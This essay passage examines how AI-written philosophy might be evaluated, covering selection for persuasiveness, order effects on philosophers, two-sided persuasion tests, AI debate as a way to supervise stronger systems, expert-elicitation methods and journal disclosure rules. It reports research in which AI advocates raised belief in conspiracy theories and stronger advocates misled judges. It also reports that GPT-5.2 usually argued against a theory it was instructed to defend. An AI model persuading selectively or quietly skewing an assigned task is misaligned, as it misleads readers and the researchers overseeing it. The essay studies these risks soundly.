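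### Choosing which positions to show

A system can choose to publish the positions that most readers will like, even though no paper can match every reader's views. Suppose it drafts answers to 100 open questions in philosophy, and 10 of the answers are correct. Three of the 10 correct drafts and 18 of the 90 incorrect ones appeal to specialists for reasons only loosely connected with truth. A specialist accepts an appealing draft with probability 0.8 and any other draft with probability 0.2.

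If the system published all 100 drafts, the average one would persuade about a third of specialists. If it could predict which drafts would appeal to specialists and published only the 21 that would, each would persuade about 16 specialists out of 20, although 18 of the 21 would be wrong. An onlooker who knew all this should be 14% confident in a published answer, up from 10% for a random draft. But if she assumed that a 16-to-4 vote came from independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, she would be about 94% confident.

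In this case, the system publishes only drafts that specialists find appealing, so they accept correct and incorrect ones at the same rate. Their votes therefore add no evidence about which drafts are correct.

Selection helps more when appeal is closely correlated with correctness. If eight of the correct drafts and nine of the incorrect ones were appealing, 47% of the published answers would be correct.

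AI-produced philosophy can be selected for persuasiveness without anyone intending it. A company may publish the outputs its testers liked, and a philosopher may keep whichever of an AI's ten drafts convinced her. Training on approval has a similar effect, because it makes the system more likely to produce what earlier readers accepted. An organiser can limit the problem by choosing the question and taking the system's first answer, but that doesn't undo any selection during training.

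### Order and framing effects on philosophers

Philosophers might be harder to sway than the people in these experiments. Some philosophers make a similar claim about intuitions, called the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that early studies of how irrelevant factors affect intuitions had tested almost only laypeople, so defenders could say the results didn't apply to trained philosophers.

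Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, a person either snatches away a drowning man's life vest or fails to offer him one. The order affected all the groups about equally. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that on one comparison the share of philosophers giving a particular judgment was 54% with one order and 73% with the other, so at least 19 in 100 would have judged differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. Among philosophers with a doctorate in ethics, the shares were 50% and 75%.

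The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Opening an AI paper on the non-identity problem with the cases that make its main premise look most natural could therefore make philosophers more likely to accept that premise.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also tested framing. They asked participants to choose between responses to a disease, with the outcomes described by either how many people would live or how many would die. The wording influenced philosophers no less than other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who reported expertise on these issues were just as susceptible.

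An order effect isn't always a mistake. The first case may draw a philosopher's attention to a consideration that bears on the second, and if she then changes her mind, she is learning something. This defense is less convincing for the disease problem, because both descriptions give the same numbers.

Philosophers also already know the standard cases, so they may have reported opinions they formed years ago instead of using their skill on something new. But settled opinions should have made them less sensitive to the order of the cases, and they weren't.

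A better reply is that a quick verdict on a short scenario differs from a careful assessment of a paper. Someone assessing a paper can look for counterexamples and check whether a conclusion follows, and these studies didn't test whether philosophers do either well. The results are most worrying for premises that rest on intuitions about cases. An organiser could test how much presentation matters by giving half the panel a version of the paper with the cases in a different order.

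### The same system on both sides

An organiser can also have the same system argue for a position to one group of specialists and against it to another. Neither group knows who wrote its paper, and the system gets the same instructions, length limit and number of drafts for each side. The organiser should recruit undecided specialists, because people who accept a position may change their minds more or less easily than people who reject it.

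Suppose an AI writes one paper for a position and another against it, and 20 undecided specialists read each paper. If each paper persuades 12 of them, the AI could have won a majority for either side, and the 12 acceptances of the position are no evidence for it. If the paper against the position persuades only four, those 12 acceptances are some evidence for it.

How much evidence winning an argument provides depends on how often the more persuasive side is also the true one. If the true side wins 65% of arguments on questions with known answers, a win has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. Nobody knows the figure for philosophical questions. One side might win because it fits what the specialists learned as students, or because the AI system was trained on more papers that defend it.

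Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a similar test with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance, even though an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

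Very large changes of mind may be better evidence. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. But participants started at about 55, so they had more room to move down than up.

The truth had more of an advantage when the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguments for the theory then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguments against it still lowered belief by 11. The same instruction would probably help less in philosophy. It could stop a system from inventing sources, but fact-checking cannot settle a disputed premise. Even the most accurate conversations in favour of a theory increased belief in it, apparently because the AI used true statements selectively.

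Getting a system to put equal effort into both sides is also difficult. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. A system might be just as unlikely to defend a philosophical position it treats as false. If it writes a weaker paper for that side, the panel's verdict partly reflects the system's bias towards one side, and validation has to come from another source. People outside the panel could read both papers and guess which side the system favoured.

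### What debate experiments add

Each specialist in the two-sided test reads only one side. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The answer it argues for is wrong half the time. A philosopher who reads a single AI paper is much like a judge in consultancy, except that she can't ask questions.

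*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on laypeople, using claims about little-known science and technology. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general view of the topic. Those who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single advocate went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

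The gain from debate was statistically significant, but judges who start below 50% would also improve if a debate merely confused them into guessing. We infer from the percentages that only about 90 people judged debates in this comparison, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Chance could also explain the gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy.

Other experiments tend to favour debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges were less accurate with a single advocate, often because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people sceptical of mainstream science judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with a single advocate, though the difference between the methods wasn't significant.

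More capable systems may make the judge's task harder. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advocates and became less accurate as a result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a finding that debate also works less well as the supervised system gets stronger.

Carro and colleagues report that debate has beaten consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Without such a text, debate hasn't consistently done better than letting judges answer alone. Philosophy is closer to the second case, because a specialist can examine the same premises and examples as the AI. It would still be sensible to give her a paper from each side, since the opposing paper might point to a step she would have missed, though it might also persuade her of a bad objection. Nobody could score her verdict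 without an agreed answer.

### Positions that take longer to defend

A true position might lose a two-sided test because it is harder to argue briefly. One sentence is enough to say that a policy wrongs nobody because it leaves nobody worse off. An opponent has to explain how an act could wrong a person without making her worse off, and then answer the counterexamples. If both papers have to be short, the simpler view has an advantage whether or not it is true. Debate experiments may have the same bias, since Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep each turn within 100 words.

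In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI arguments against conspiracy theories still worked when the researchers halved the length of the replies or replaced the conversation with a single message. Shortening a true argument therefore doesn't always make it much less persuasive. But a well-chosen fact can discredit a conspiracy theory in a few lines, while a philosophical reply may depend on a distinction that takes pages to explain.

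An organiser could run the test with papers of 1,000 and 10,000 words. If one side does as well as or better than the other only in the longer papers, the short test was probably unfair to it. It would not be enough for that side's longer paper to be more convincing than its shorter one, because Hackenburg's results suggest that an AI with more room to make claims is more persuasive whether or not the claims are accurate.

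## Collecting expert judgements before they influence one another

Specialists who judge an AI's paper can also influence one another, even with very little contact. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's answers on two more, and nothing on the other two.

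When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became more similar, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so an onlooker typically had to include one more student at each end to find a range that contained it. The students nevertheless became more confident.

Their confidence wasn't entirely misplaced. If we measure errors and spread by squared distances, then:

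Error of the group's average = average error of its members − spread of their answers

If the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must shrink too. A student who moved towards the others therefore tended to end up nearer the truth. But an onlooker learned no more from the group's average than before, and the narrower spread made the answer look more certain than it was. Deference can likewise make each specialist more accurate while making their agreement less informative.

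### When influence helps

In some later experiments, discussion made groups' answers more accurate. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then spent a minute agreeing on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

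A second chance to think can't explain the improvement, because people's revised answers to questions they hadn't discussed were less than 3% more accurate. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, such as taking the median. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions.

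The best results came from combining the judgements of people who had talked in different groups. Discussion made judgements more alike within each group but further apart between groups, so errors from different groups could still cancel out.

Whether influence helps also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrating influence in a few people tended to help when a few first estimates were far too high, because those estimates then had less effect on the average. This benefit probably matters less for a panel of philosophers estimating probabilities, since no estimate can exceed 1.

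According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020), a talkative or persuasive person can gain far more influence in open discussion than in an exchange of numerical estimates. If that person is no more accurate than the others, the chance that she moves the group in the right direction is roughly the share of members whose estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth. Suppose an AI's answer is correct, and five specialists give it probabilities of 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 95%. The average is 44%, and only one specialist is above it. If each of the five is equally likely to dominate the discussion, there is an 80% chance that the discussion will lower the group's confidence in the correct answer.

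Two other experiments used questions that people could answer by reasoning. Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, gave groups of 20 people three puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. In most of the groups whose members could see some of the others' answers, correct answers spread over five rounds. Members adopted these answers from one another, but their groups did no better on the next puzzle than people who had worked alone. An organiser could similarly test specialists who accept the AI's argument by asking them to apply it to a case that the paper doesn't discuss.

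In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) had 52 students answer five multiple-choice questions ten times each, with feedback on how others had answered. A correct answer earned ten tokens and "I am not sure" earned six. About half of the answers that began as "not sure" were correct by the last round, compared with about a quarter of those that began wrong. Groups could easily end up wrong when a wrong answer seemed obviously right. The conclusion of a well-written but fallacious paper might seem right in the same way.

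### Four procedures

*Structured elicitation* is a fixed procedure for collecting expert judgements, usually privately first, then with discussion. The main procedures differ in when experts can influence one another.

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a question anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they revise their own. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Lorenz's students went through a very similar process. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's name from influencing the others, but the experts stop being independent as soon as they read the first summary. An organiser who wants independent judgements should keep the first-round answers and report them separately.

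IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* describes a process in which experts first study the background material and give an anonymous estimate with reasons. They then compare their estimates, discuss the differences and make a second anonymous estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so nobody has to agree to a group verdict. Only the first estimates are independent, though anonymity makes it easier for experts to hold out against the group in the second round.

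In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, each expert privately writes down a range of plausible values and how likely she thinks each part of it is. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's judgements and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on one probability distribution, which should represent what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This last step completely removes the experts' independence. If 12 specialists thought an AI's answer was probably right and 8 thought it was almost certainly wrong, a single agreed distribution could hide the split.

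Cooke's classical model doesn't require experts to exchange views. They answer the questions of interest and also *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. The analyst then gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the seed questions were about past changes in food prices, and the experts sent their estimates of future changes confidentially to a facilitator. This keeps their judgements independent throughout, except for the influence of training and information they share. But if one or two experts receive most of the weight, the result loses most of the benefit of having a panel.

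Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the scoring works. For each seed, an expert usually gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values create four bins with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If s is the share of true answers that actually fall in each bin and N is the number of seeds, the analyst calculates:

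T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Her weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

Overconfidence lowers an expert's score sharply. With 20 seeds, a well-calibrated expert should expect two true answers to fall outside her 90% ranges, one above and one below. If this happens and the other 18 split evenly, she scores 1. An expert with six answers outside, three on each side, scores about 0.10, and one with ten outside scores about 0.0001. If the three experts are equally informative, the first gets about 90% of the weight.

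### How well the procedures predict

The repliCATS project used IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports a validation experiment in which five groups of five people assessed 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Their combined predictions were on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). The area under the curve was 0.94, so a finding that replicated would get a higher probability than one that didn't about 94% of the time.

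Surveys and prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome, were between 61% and 86% accurate in earlier studies. Because repliCATS was tested on only 25 findings, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 65% to 94%, so it could be better or worse than most of them. The participants also didn't try another method on the same findings. Fraser and colleagues warn that some participants may have known the results of the replications, which were already public. Most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers, so they may have been better informed than a typical panel.

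*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which appears to report the same experiment, found that participants who considered a broader range of reasons made more accurate predictions. This is a correlation, and better forecasters may simply have written more, but it adds some support for collecting written reasons along with the estimates.

The evidence for weighting experts by their records is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a review in which Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. However, the reviewers measured success with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights, so the result doesn't show that the weights would also do better on new questions.

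Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite other research in which weighting experts equally did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used language models as the experts, found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong and that Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable. An organiser who recruits only established specialists on the non-identity problem may therefore gain little from weighting them unequally.

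Seeds that resemble one another also provide less information than their number suggests. If food prices rose everywhere because of one bad harvest, a well-calibrated expert could miss on many seeds for that one reason. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Accounting for this can change how much weight each expert gets. When Calleo assumed that the seeds in 45 published studies carried only 50% to 80% as much information as independent ones, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

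### Substitutes for known answers in philosophy

An organiser can reasonably test food-price forecasters on past prices. Philosophers have no similar set of settled answers about whom an act can wrong, so the organiser would have to weight their judgements by their performance on something else.

Logic problems could be used to weight philosophers' judgements because they have definite answers, and a philosopher who can't recognise an invalid argument shouldn't have much say about a complicated one. But someone can follow every inference in a paper and still judge its premises poorly. Nearly all specialists may also get the easier problems right, which would give them nearly equal weights, while harder problems would favour those who work on logic. Ten problems of the same type may measure little more than whether someone knows the method for solving that type.

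Detecting certified flaws in philosophy papers is closer to the task, because it requires specialists to check arguments in their own field, but it doesn't test their judgement of premises that the whole field takes for granted. Individual scores would also be very noisy. If one specialist catches 60% of flaws, another catches 40%, and each reads ten flawed papers, the weaker specialist will do at least as well as the stronger one about 24% of the time. At two days per paper, even this poor measurement would take each specialist 20 days, and adding sound papers to test for false alarms would take longer. A better use of the flaws would be to measure how well the panel as a whole distinguishes flawed papers from sound ones, and to give its members equal weights.

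A third substitute is to ask each specialist to predict how her colleagues will answer. The organiser can check these predictions within days, but they test how well she knows the profession rather than whether her own philosophical judgements are correct. For example, a philosopher in Vienna in 1930 could have perfectly predicted her circle's support for logical positivism and still been wrong to share it.

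One aggregation method uses such predictions differently. It chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. This works when people who know the right answer also know that others will get it wrong. For example, someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may expect many people to say Sydney. But a philosopher with a mistaken fringe view also knows that most of her colleagues reject it, so a surprisingly popular answer in philosophy may just be a fringe view with more supporters than people realised.

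Discussion can partly replace weighting if a group learns whom to trust. In simulations from *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, averaging beat discussion when members had similar skills, but groups of mixed ability did better with discussion in the long run because members discovered who performed best. Philosophers rarely get feedback on who performed best, so a group might instead learn to follow whoever argues most confidently.

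### Adapting the procedures to an AI's paper

*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes IDEA as a model for peer review, which resembles judging a philosophy paper more than forecasting does. A panel judging an AI-produced position would need another stage before the specialists read anything.

At this stage, the organiser asks each specialist an open question: does a policy that runs down natural resources wrong the people who later live with the shortages, and if so, how? Each specialist gives an answer, reasons for it and a probability that it is right. "Undecided" should be an option, because Girard's results suggest that people who start with a definite wrong answer learn less, though those people may simply have been harder to teach. The organiser shouldn't ask about the AI's answer directly, since that would reveal it. She could include it in a list of five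 rival answers and ask for a probability for each, but then nobody who saw the list could count as having thought of the AI's answer unaided.

Asking specialists for their views before they read the AI's paper makes it possible to tell those who already held its view from those who changed their minds after reading it. Asking them afterwards is a poor substitute, because people don't reliably remember what they used to think. A few specialists should answer the open question twice without reading the paper in between. Their answers would show how much opinions change when people merely think again, as answers to the undiscussed questions did in Navajas's experiment.

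After reading the paper, each specialist should write down her verdict and reasons before hearing from anyone else. She should include which premise she finds weakest and what objection she tried. If ten specialists accept the conclusion and all repeat the paper's own example, the same vivid passage may have won them over. If they give different reasons or rule out different objections, they are more likely to have done some checking of their own.

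Discussion can then spread an objection that only one person noticed. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least three spot it is only about 16%, but the chance that at least one does is 83%. If that person can explain the flaw clearly enough for everyone to see it, discussion will greatly improve the group's verdict. But she could also talk the others into a bad objection. If each member has a 5% chance of thinking of a persuasive but mistaken objection to a sound paper, there is a 23% chance that the group will hear at least one.

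The organiser should therefore report the private verdicts separately from those given after discussion. She should also divide 20 specialists into four groups that don't communicate with one another, so that a mistake in one can't spread to the rest. After discussion, agreement among the five people in a group may be little better evidence than one person's verdict, but agreement between groups is stronger evidence.

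Keeping the specialists apart does not make their judgements independent if they all consult the same AI model in private. The simplest rule is to ban AI help until everyone has submitted a first verdict, but a ban is hard to enforce when people work at home for several days. The organiser could instead provide a model, log every question and answer, and ask the specialists to report any other AI use. The organiser could then check whether an objection came from the specialist or the model, and whether several specialists received the same advice. The specialists should not consult the system that wrote the paper, since it could simply defend its own argument.

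### Reaching the answer without seeing it

Some specialists should work on the problem without seeing the AI's answer. If one of them reaches the same answer independently, that is usually much stronger evidence that it is correct than if someone reads the paper and accepts it. A reader only has to accept or reject the answer, and can easily accept a clever mistake. A specialist who starts from the open question could go wrong in many ways, so she is unlikely to make the same mistake as the AI.

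An acceptance from a reader who is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose that a specialist working alone would reach the AI's answer with probability 0.1 if it is correct and 0.01 if it is incorrect. If she reaches it, the likelihood ratio is 10, which is about as strong as the evidence from six more acceptances than rejections among independent readers who are each right 60% of the time.

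Most specialists working alone won't reach the AI's answer even if it is correct. If each has a 10% chance of reaching it when it is correct and a 1% chance when it is not, each failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. Ten failures then divide an onlooker's odds that the answer is correct by about 2.6, provided the specialists work independently. If one of the ten succeeds, the combined ratio is about 4.2 in favour of the answer. In the running example, nobody had defended the AI's answer before, despite decades of work on the non-identity problem. The chance of success is therefore probably well below 10%, and an organiser might recruit 50 specialists without any of them reaching the answer.

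Someone running the test could make it easier by giving specialists the AI's first premise or a new distinction from its paper and asking what follows. An expert who completed the argument this way would provide weaker evidence than one who worked without a hint, because the hint could lead her to the same mistake the AI made. But she would still have had to find the remaining steps herself.

The argument for unprompted agreement fails when a mistake is tempting. Many people working separately on the bat-and-ball problem would say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. If their training would lead specialists working alone to an answer whether or not it was correct, their rediscovery of it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the answer is correct. An AI system trained on the same literature may have reached the answer in the same way. Rediscovery is therefore most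 valuable when the answer is surprising and the specialist reaches it by different reasoning from the AI's.

Judges also have to decide whether a specialist's answer matches the AI's. A judge who knows the AI's answer may read it into a specialist's vague remark that a policy can wrong "future people as a group". To prevent this, the organiser could give judges the specialist's answer and five others, one of them the AI's, without saying which is the AI's, and ask which of the five, if any, matches the specialist's. The AI's paper must also stay unpublished until the specialists finish, and the specialists must not use AI models, which might give them the same answer.

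## Journal rules on AI disclosure and the loss of blind review

An organiser who runs her own panel can hide an AI's authorship until every specialist has given a verdict. This is harder for journals, because many ask authors to declare how they used AI. Referees who see the declaration know the source before they judge the paper, but if the editor withholds it, a referee may spend two days on a paper she would have refused on principle to review.

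Some academics decline to review papers that disclose AI use. In April 2026 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij published a letter refusing to review a paper after she noticed that its authors had declared using ChatGPT. According to kwnorton's *Quantum Humans and Engineered Intelligence*, she called this a personal choice but offered the letter to others to adapt. Kenny Easwaran, who edits a journal, seems to agree that referees have some claim to know about AI use. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, he says he apologised to a referee after identifying a paper as AI-written only once the referee's comments had arrived.

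When referees who are wary of AI decline to review AI papers, an acceptance can become weaker evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose half of a journal's referees are wary and accept 50% of sound AI papers and 20% of flawed ones, while the other half accept 80% and 60%. If they all review, sound papers are accepted 65% of the time and flawed ones 40%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the wary half decline, the rates are 80% and 60%, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. But if the wary referees would have rejected every AI paper, their declining would not change the ratio.

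In the same discussion, a commenter, Matt L, argued that referees should see authors' declarations. He sometimes reviews papers outside his main area, and knowing that an author had used AI to search the literature would affect how far he trusted the citations. Another commenter, Eric, replied that a referee who can't judge a paper without knowing how the author produced it should decline to review it. Matt L answered that he warns editors when a paper is outside his main area, but they almost always want him anyway because referees are hard to find.

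An editor could meet part of Matt L's need by having someone check the references before sending the paper to a referee. The referee could then rely on them without learning whether AI was used. Showing her the declaration would also affect how she reads papers by people, because she would learn from a statement that nobody used AI that a person wrote the paper, and she might read it less carefully.

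### What journals and publishers require

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published the article that Claude had mostly written under Simon Goldstein's direction. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes the editor's hope that people would debate whether journals should require even more prominent disclosure. Later that month, Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports, the journal banned AI-authored work. Under the ban, the only authors with AI authorship to disclose are those who have broken the rule, and they have every reason not to disclose it.

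The journal *Ethics* announced its AI policy in December 2025. The philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos understood it as a preference for work produced without any help from AI. The limits of such a rule are unclear. One commenter on Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) asked whether authors could still give ChatGPT an awkward sentence and choose the best of its rewordings. The policy is stricter for referees, who should not use AI to generate any part of a report.

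Publishers mostly base their rules on responsibility. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* rejects AI-generated papers primarily because AI tools can't take responsibility for them. In 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said that an AI tool can't be an author for the same reason. It also told authors to describe their use of AI in the paper. The Open Library of Humanities thinks authors can't be expected to declare every use, since they may not realise that ordinary software contains AI. Its *ai policy* requires them to check their work thoroughly and take sole responsibility for any errors.

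Where an author declares AI use can affect whether referees learn of it. Referees will read a declaration in the manuscript unless the editor removes it, but a statement on the submission form can stay with the editor. Daily Nous reminds referees who suspect AI that the author may have disclosed a permitted use during submission, so evidently referees don't always see what the author told the journal.

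### What journals are for

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt think the main purpose of philosophy journals is to spread excellent philosophy, so editors should judge AI papers primarily on their excellence. They would still let some journals publish only human work. Their *Sponsorship Model* requires at least one human sponsor for every AI paper. For example, two logicians might ask an AI for an original survey of a large literature, then check the manuscript and its citations themselves and submit it as AI work that they vouch for. The journal would review it like any other submission.

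Eva and colleagues suggest limits to keep AI papers from overwhelming journals, such as one sponsored paper per philosopher per year, or at least three sponsors for each paper. A limit would make sponsors more selective, which should raise the quality of the papers they send. If 20% of an AI's drafts are sound, and a sponsor approves 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones, a third of the sponsored papers will be sound.

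Referees may also defer to a paper's sponsor. A referee who learns that a respected logician has vouched for a paper may check it less carefully, and anyone who then counts the referee's opinion as well as the logician's will be counting the logician's twice. The editor should therefore hide the sponsor's name as well as the AI's.

The philosopher Peter Singer reached a similar view in a November 2026 commentary, which appears in Your Democracy's *why reject the best?*. He co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* but stresses that this is his own opinion, not the journal's policy. He asks why the journal should reject an AI's article if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the journal's standards. He thinks a false claim of authorship is a reason to object to the missing disclosure, not to publication. Contributors would describe their role as author, co-author, prompter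 or "corresponding agent", someone who only submits the article and deals with the editors. Editors would check the claim with AI-detection software and print the role and the detector's estimate beside the published article.

Singer doesn't say whether referees would know the contributor's role. The Journal of Controversial Ideas already requires authors to remove identifying information for blind review, even if they plan to publish under their own names. The editors could treat the contributor's role the same way. Referees would then judge the article blind, and readers would learn the source when it was published.

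Udo Schuklenk would have editors ask even less. *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (Schuklenk 2026) proposes that a named guarantor take responsibility for a paper by submitting it, whoever composed it. Editors would judge the work, and employers or funders who wanted to know who deserved the credit could investigate for themselves. This would keep reviews free of any AI label. But if nobody ever learned that an AI had produced a position, the referees' acceptance could not count as evidence about AI philosophy.

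Philosophers who want human-only journals often reject the idea that a journal exists to collect the best papers. The psychologist Bloom reports in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?* that Pinillos asked colleagues why philosophy should differ from medicine, where a journal would be badly wrong to reject a cure because AI had found it. Some replied that philosophy is a conversation, and others that it is a game. One said using AI in a paper would be like looking up the answer to a word puzzle. Bloom answered that serious scholars have to give up some pleasures, since nobody would respect a cancer researcher who did worse work than she could have.

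Daniel Greco made a related argument in the Daily Nous discussion, using Bernard Suits's definition of a game as, roughly, an activity in which people accept obstacles for the sake of overcoming them. He argued that philosophers would be treating philosophy as a game if they kept out AI papers that improved people's understanding just so that people could go on seeking it unaided. Greco doesn't think AI writes such papers yet, and he says he shares some of his critics' anxieties.

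Daniel Groll replied that a cure for cancer helps patients who don't understand it, whereas people benefit from a philosophy paper only if they can appreciate it. He worries that they will lose this ability if they stop doing philosophy themselves. A commenter objected that people can appreciate paintings without knowing how to paint. But checking an argument takes more than appreciating it. Eli Alshanetsky pointed out in the same discussion that people evaluate an answer by comparing it with genuine alternatives, and that they need to be able to think of some without AI. This is a good reason to keep training philosophers to write their own papers. It is a weaker reason to keep AI papers out of journals, because reviewing them would also exercise the ability to find objections.

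### Rules that nobody can verify

Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel that an expert's choice of words is useful evidence, but he objects to making human authorship a condition of publication. Editors can enforce rules against plagiarism by tracing the original text, but AI-written prose has no original to find, so an author needs either a reputation editors trust or a style they recognise as human. He thinks this would end even the pretence of anonymous peer review. He expects people writing in a second language to suffer most, because editors judge whether prose sounds human mostly by whether it sounds like an insider's.

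An editor could consider the author's reputation without revealing it to the referees, but referees form their own suspicions about AI use. An associate professor told Daily Nous that after about 20 minutes they were completely convinced a submission was mostly or entirely AI-written. The editor was less sure, and the professor rejected the paper with brief comments. Daily Nous recommends that a referee in this position stop reading and write to the editor, since her suspicion may distort her assessment. If the editor says she is wrong, she can finish the review, though she may not fully believe the editor.

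Detectors might replace some of this guesswork. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* now uses Pangram. Singer cites a 2025 study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, who tested 1,992 human passages and matching AI ones and found error rates of "essentially zero" on medium and longer texts. None of the passages came from academic articles. According to a commenter on Daily Nous, Pangram classed a blogger's essay as entirely human, a fragment of it as entirely AI-written, and a fragment of that fragment as entirely human. This is one anecdote about short texts, so it doesn't contradict the study.

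The AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to enforce the rules of its 2026 track for position papers. It announced that it would reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review and ask for evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123. Those figures imply about 970 submissions. If people had written 700 of them, a false-positive rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about seven human-written papers.

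Even a perfect detector would only identify who wrote the prose. Goldstein supplied the thesis of his paper and Claude wrote most of the text, so a detector would flag it. If an AI had invented the thesis and argument and a philosopher had written them up in her own words, the detector would not flag the paper. That paper would be a better test of an AI's ability to do philosophy, but only the author could tell the journal that the ideas came from an AI.

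Authors rarely disclose that they used AI. According to a commenter on Daily Nous, He and Bu's *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* found that only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* mentions an estimate that one in eight biomedical papers now contains AI-generated text. If the same were true of the 75,000, about 9,400 would contain such text and fewer than 1% of those would disclose it. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of papers.

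Authors may not disclose AI use because doing so feels like admitting wrongdoing. In *AI Revolution or Revulsion?* (Association for Psychological Science), one journal editor calls most disclosure policies largely incoherent and says that many demand an admission or even a confession.

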